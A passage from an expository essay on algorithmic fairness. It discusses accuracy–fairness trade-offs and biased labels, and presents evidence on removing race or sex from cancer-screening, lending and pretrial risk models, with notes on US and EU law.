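P₀(x) and P₁(x) are the shares of a group's negative and positive cases with features x, and the minimum is over all u between 0 and 1. C is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. If positive and negative cases are equally common, the best classifier's error rate is at most e⁻ᶜ. Their theorem implies that when C differs between groups, equal opportunity makes the classifier less accurate for at least one group, with accuracy and fairness both measured by approximations of this kind.

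In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4, so C is 2. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so C is 1.125. The most accurate cut-off for the advantaged group is 2, which wrongly rejects 2.3% of its qualified people. For the disadvantaged group it is 2.5, which wrongly rejects 6.7%. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 brings that group's rejection rate down to 2.3% as well, but raises its overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

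Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always ideal distributions for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the example, it is enough to suppose that unqualified people in the disadvantaged group should have averaged 0 on the exam instead of 1. The theorem does not show that this is true, and it would mean that the exam had overrated these people, which is an unusual account of discrimination. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that many ideal distributions are possible and suggest choosing the one closest to the observed data. This rule selects a distribution, but it gives no evidence that the data would have had that distribution without bias.

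Their criterion for collecting more data does not depend on an ideal world. A new feature increases a group's separability, C, if and only if it helps predict the label once the existing features are known. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second, independent test on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. C rises to 1.25. If the rate of wrongful rejections stays at 2.3%, the share of unqualified people who pass falls from 15.9% to 12.3%.

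Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, propose modeling a fair world in which the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. The analyst draws a causal graph and, for each person in the disadvantaged group, replaces every value the attribute affects, including the label, with the value at the same rank in the other group. In 25 simulations, models trained with a stronger fairness penalty had a lower AUC on the original test data but a higher AUC on the fair-world data.

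Leininger and colleagues then applied two versions of the method to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Training and testing on transformed data narrowed the gap in predictions from 19 points to about 1, while AUC went from 0.716 to 0.712 or 0.713. These AUCs were measured against different labels, so they don't show that fairness requires almost no loss of accuracy. The transformation also partly guarantees the result, because it removes group differences from the labels used to evaluate the models. The researchers state that they treated every effect of race as unjust and assumed that their causal graph was correct. A lender who considers some effects legitimate would construct a different fair world and might get a different result.

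### Objections and replies

Cooper and Abrams object to the usual research on trade-offs because it assumes that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed, that mathematical equality can represent fairness, that we can measure both without regard to history, and that collecting more data about marginalized people is a reasonable remedy. They argue that these unexamined assumptions can cause research meant to reduce unfairness to increase it.

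The findings on biased labels support their first and third points. Their second point also applies to several of the proposed remedies, because fairness means statistical equality between groups in both Blum and Stangl's proof and the modeled fair world.

Dutta and colleagues answer the objection about data collection by distinguishing surveillance without consent from cases where people seek a loan, a job or treatment. Such people may welcome an interview or a further medical test if they would otherwise be rejected, and an organization can collect the extra information from everyone. This reply is convincing for applicants, but it does not cover people who never applied for anything, such as defendants.

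The assumption that groups have equal base rates is the hardest to defend in general. Blum and Stangl concede that it may not be realistic everywhere, though they cite evidence that it holds for some crimes. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) assumes that intellectual potential is equally distributed across groups even if university grades are not, and notes that this may not hold for every choice of target. The target matters because people with equal potential may have had unequal schooling or wealth, which can create real differences in who repays a loan next year. A lender that attributed the whole gap in recorded repayment to bad records would make more loans that fail. Correcting a false label and compensating for a real disadvantage are both defensible aims, but only the first makes predictions of the actual outcome more accurate.

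### What an organization can do

The first step is to audit the labels. Someone who does not know the employees' groups or original ratings can reassess a random sample from each group. In the employer's example, 54 of group 2's 284 poor ratings are wrong, or 19%. If an audit of 100 of these poor ratings found 19 errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 28%. Even the low end is well above the error rate of about 3% at which the classifier that does not use the group becomes more accurate. The audit should check good ratings too, since errors in a group's favor have different effects from errors against it.

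A better label may already exist. An employer could use sales figures alongside managers' ratings, and a hospital could use illness instead of cost. Even if the better label is available for only some people, the organization can train on the old label and test on the new one, as Defrance and colleagues did. It should still check whether the new label is also biased. Sales figures, for instance, depend on which territory a manager assigns.

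Checking the existing labels does not help if the problem is that people are missing from the data. Rateike and colleagues describe policies that give every applicant some chance of acceptance, so the organization learns what happens to people it would normally reject. Their own method also learns from the features of rejected applicants, which makes its decisions more stable over time. Accepting people at random is easier to justify when making small loans than when releasing defendants.

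When no better label is available, an organization can calculate accuracy under several assumptions about the errors. The employer knows the ratings but not how many of group 2's good performers the managers misjudged. If the errors were random, the results would be:

| Share of group 2's good performers rated as poor | True accuracy with the group | True accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
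| 4% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| 20% | 74.0% | 78.0% |

The employer can then report that removing group information lowers accuracy by 0.8 points if every rating is right, but raises it if managers misjudged more than 4% of group 2's good performers.

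## Removing race or sex from medical, credit and recidivism models

In several well-documented cases from medicine, lending and criminal justice, removing race or sex hardly changed a model's overall accuracy, but it changed who would get a cancer screening, a loan or release before trial. Leaving out race helped Black borrowers in one set of loans but would have moved Black patients down the list for cancer screening. Leaving out sex harmed women in three sets of loans because they were lower credit risks than men.

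*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) compared models of colorectal cancer risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US online lending platform. The table shows their results alongside figures from New York City court records.

| Outcome to predict | Removed | Overall result with it | Overall result without it | Effect of removal on particular groups |
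|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer within 10 years | Race | AUC 0.613 | AUC 0.606 | Black people's share of the higher-risk half fell from 74.4% to 66.1% |
| Default on a personal loan | Race and sex | AUC 0.667 | AUC 0.665 | Approval rates fell by 1.5 points for women and rose by 3 points for Black applicants |
| Missed court date, if half of defendants are released | Race | 8.35% of those released miss court | 8.38% miss court | Black men's share of those released rose from 63.6% to 69.5% |

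### How an average hides one group's loss

A model is calibrated for a group if its estimates match the group's actual rates. Without the sensitive attribute, a model can be calibrated for the whole population but not for each group, because overestimates for one group cancel underestimates for another.

Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for loans with identical files, and 12% of the men and 7% of the women would default. A model that does not use sex predicts an 11% risk of default for everyone. This is right on average, but 1 point too low for the men and 4 points too high for the women. The smaller group gets the larger error because the average is closer to the majority's rate. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it refuses all the women, but it would approve them all if the model used sex.

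Overall accuracy and AUC can miss this error, but comparing predicted and actual rates within each group reveals it.

### Colorectal cancer and family history

Zink and colleagues used logistic regression to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, of whom 69% were Black and the rest white. The first version of the model used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The second added race and let the effect of family history differ between Black and white people. They tested both versions on a held-out half of the data.

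Leaving out race lowered the AUC from 0.611 to 0.608 among Black participants and from 0.613 to 0.612 among white participants. The AUC for all participants together fell more, by 0.007, because race mainly helps to rank Black people relative to white people. Even that drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). An AUC of about 0.61 is weak, with or without race.

The effect on screening could be much larger. If doctors screened the half of the test group with the highest estimated risk, leaving out race would remove about 1,600 Black participants from a list of roughly 19,500 people. Assuming the test group had the same racial mix as the full dataset, the model without race would select about 48% of Black participants and 55% of white ones, compared with about 54% and 41% for the model with race. Cancer was slightly more common among the Black participants, at 1.5% compared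 with 1.3%, and the model without race underestimated their risk.

Race improved the predictions partly because a recorded family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease among white participants but not among Black participants. After accounting for age, white participants with a recorded family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer as those without one. Among Black participants, the ratio was 0.98. Black participants were less likely to report a family history and more likely to say they did not know, although their cancer rate was higher. Zink and colleagues conclude that the family history data are less reliable for Black patients, perhaps because doctors never asked or patients had never been told about their relatives' cancer.

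A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. The one here multiplied the odds by 1.26, which is too little for white people and too much for Black people. It also treats having no recorded history as equally strong evidence of low risk in both groups, whereas the model with race estimated that, among people with no recorded history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

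However, missing histories alone are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Suppose a family history multiplies the odds by 1.74 in both groups, but is unrecorded for half of the Black participants who have one. Including these people in the "no history" group would raise its risk only slightly, so a recorded history would still multiply the odds by about 1.7. Some recorded histories may be wrong, or the groups may differ in another way, such as how people with a family history are screened. Zink and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when they accounted for education, income and insurance, and when they coded family history in other ways. Including race improves the predictions whatever the cause, but better record-keeping can replace it only if poor records are the cause.

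### The case for removing race from medicine anyway

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) argues that race adjustments in medicine may direct more attention or resources to white patients than to minority patients. For example, an equation that US laboratories used for years to estimate kidney function multiplied the result for Black patients by about 1.16. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate is below 60, but a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 55 received a result of 64, which could delay specialist care. In 2021 a task force of US kidney organizations recommended an equation without race, and in 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended the same change for lung function tests.

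Including race made Black patients look healthier in the kidney equation and at higher risk in the cancer model. Removing it therefore gives them more access to care under the kidney equation and less under the cancer model. A hospital can find out which effect removing race would have by counting the patients in each group who would cross the treatment threshold.

Other objections remain even if an adjustment improves predictions and helps the disadvantaged group. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs and that doctors have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences. An adjustment also cannot correct a biased label, such as a diagnosis that doctors miss more often in one group. Zink and colleagues present race adjustment as a way to cope with existing medical data and argue that health equity will also require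 better data.

### Lending without sex

Removing sex from a credit model hurts women when they are better risks than men with similar files. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulates lending under different countries' laws, using a large public dataset from the lender Home Credit. INSEAD Knowledge illustrates the paper's explanation with a woman who has three years of work experience and is as likely to repay as a man who has five. If most past borrowers were men, a model that doesn't use sex learns the standard that fits men and rejects her.

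In the simulation, leaving out sex increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and lowered profit by about 0.25%. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing repayment rates among approved men and women. If approved women repay more often, the lender may be holding them to a stricter standard. But a ratio of 2.8 does not show how wide the gap was, and repayment rates can differ even if the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone. Suppose it approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, and most approved women have a risk of 2% while most approved men have a risk of 8%. The women will repay more often.

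Kelley and colleagues found that where lenders may collect data on sex but not use it in individual decisions, balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data reduced discrimination but lowered profit. A lender that operates in several countries could train a model to predict applicants' sex where the law allows it to collect the data, then use the predictions elsewhere. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. However, a court might treat this deliberate use of a proxy as use of sex itself.

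For the European car loans, leaving out sex also led to more rejections of women, who were just over a quarter of the borrowers. Andreeva and Matuszyk similarly argue that a ban on using sex prevents women from signaling that they are good risks. Accuracy barely changed when they removed only sex, but it fell significantly when they also removed the features associated with it.

### Lending without race and sex

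Coots and colleagues avoided the problem with repayment rates by comparing profits. If a lender estimates risk correctly and charges interest to match, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. They analyzed 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. They estimated borrowers' sex from their names, and their race from their names and where they lived.

Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. This suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers paid too little.

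To find out why, Coots and colleagues trained gradient boosting models on the variables the lender used. The model without race and sex underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. A model with both was calibrated for every group. It would approve more women and fewer Black applicants, and raise the average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

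They also tested two other explanations for the gaps in profit. The first was that the lender accepted lower returns from safer borrowers, but it aimed for higher returns from Black and male borrowers. The second was that those borrowers were better at shopping around, but the gaps remained in a simulation where everyone accepted the first offer.

The main weakness is that the lender did not share its risk scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. But they found the same pattern in the interest rates the lender charged. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Errors in guessing borrowers' race may have made the differences look smaller than they were.

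People can reasonably disagree about whether these results count against removing race. Coots and colleagues treat any price difference that risk does not explain as a disparity, including one that favors Black borrowers. Someone who wants to widen access to credit for a group with less wealth may welcome that effect, but would find it harder to defend the higher prices for women.

### Court dates and reoffending

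US criminal risk tools generally leave out race, though many include sex. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, describe the main objection to such tools as a fear that they will harm racial justice while safely reducing imprisonment. Leaving out race may not prevent that harm, because criminal history and the current charge are linked to race.

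Records from New York City make it possible to compare several ways of removing race. They cover 264,379 cases between 2008 and 2013 in which courts released a Black or white man before trial. Of these men, 16% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white defendants later missed a court date. Four linear models predict this from age, criminal history, past missed court dates, the current charge and average income in the county of arrest:

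1. The first model also uses race.
2. The second leaves race out.
3. The third uses race to estimate the weight of each feature, but then gives everyone the same average value for race when it makes predictions.
4. The fourth estimates the weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone.

The third model is meant to remove proxy effects. For example, a drunk-driving charge was three times as common among white defendants as among Black defendants. It lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 6.4 percentage points when the model included race and by 7.2 points when it did not, and the extra 0.8 points came from the charge's association with race.

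If a court used these models to release half of the defendants, about 132,000 men, leaving out race would lead to the release of roughly 7,800 Black men in place of white men, with only about 40 more missed court dates. The third model would raise the Black share of those released from 69.5% to 70.4%, and 8.40% of those released would miss court. The fourth model's results were almost the same, at 70.3% and 8.42%. The only noticeable loss came when the court released 90% of defendants, where 12.9% missed court with the fourth model, compared with 12.6% with each of the others.

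The losses are small partly because all the models predict poorly. Even with race, the first explains only 4.5% of the variation in who misses court, and the second explains 4.3%. Many defendants therefore have similar estimated risks, and swapping those near the cut-off makes little difference. The losses might be larger with a more accurate model.

A model that leaves out race tends to overestimate the risk that white defendants will miss court, because Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than white defendants with otherwise similar records. Johndrow and Lum's adjustment of the Broward County data had a similar effect, raising the false positive rate for white and Hispanic defendants.

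The New York data are limited because they leave out everyone whom judges kept in jail and because a missed court date is not a new crime. With a new arrest as the outcome instead, the third and fourth models also increased the share of Black men released, though arrest records may contain label bias.

Leaving out race can also lead to errors that differ by racial group, as it did with a federal tool called PATTERN. Congress provided for such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018, and according to Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022), it helps identify prisoners who may qualify for early release. UrbanFaith's *Criminal justice algorithms* reports that the tool overpredicted reoffending for some racial groups and underpredicted it for others. Compared with white prisoners, it underpredicted reoffending by Native American men by 12% to 15%, and violent reoffending by Black men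 by 4% to 5%. Including race could reduce these errors, but it would make early release harder for the groups whose risk the tool now underestimates.

Removing sex has a more predictable effect. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that criminal risk assessments tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending. A tool that omits sex can therefore keep women in custody even though they are less likely to reoffend than men with the same score.

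### What the law forbids, permits and requires

US lenders may not use race or sex in credit decisions, even to correct a model's errors. They are also banned from collecting this information, but that ban does not cover mortgages, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many mortgage lenders to report it. Until recently, the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also recognized disparate impact, in wording that dated from 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer-law organization.

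In April 2026 the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a rule that removes disparate impact from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) regulation, effective July 21, 2026. The rule also restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. NCLC connects the rule to a 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using disparate impact, and objects that it reverses 50 years of consistent interpretation. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the law. The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages.

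The change affects models like the one Coots and colleagues reconstructed. Under the old rule, women whom such a model overcharged could argue that it had an unlawful disparate impact, so lenders had a reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The regulation no longer supports that argument, but adding sex to the model to correct the prices would still be disparate treatment.

Using race in criminal justice risk tools raises a constitutional question because US courts apply strict scrutiny to most government decisions that classify people by race. Some legal scholars argue that using race only to estimate a model's weights, as the third New York model does, should be lawful because two people who differ only in race get the same score. A 2019 New York law requires pretrial risk tools to be tested for accuracy and free of racial and sex bias, which is hard to check without data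 on race and sex.

European law initially allowed insurers to set different prices for men and women if statistics justified it. The European Court of Justice struck down that provision in March 2011. Insurers had warned that women, who are safer drivers, would pay more for car insurance. But according to research that Andreeva and Matuszyk cite, men and women continued to pay different premiums because insurers could still use proxies such as occupation.

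The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Most credit scoring systems count as high-risk. Data on sex is not in the specially protected category, so a European lender does not need this exception to compare its model's errors for men and women.
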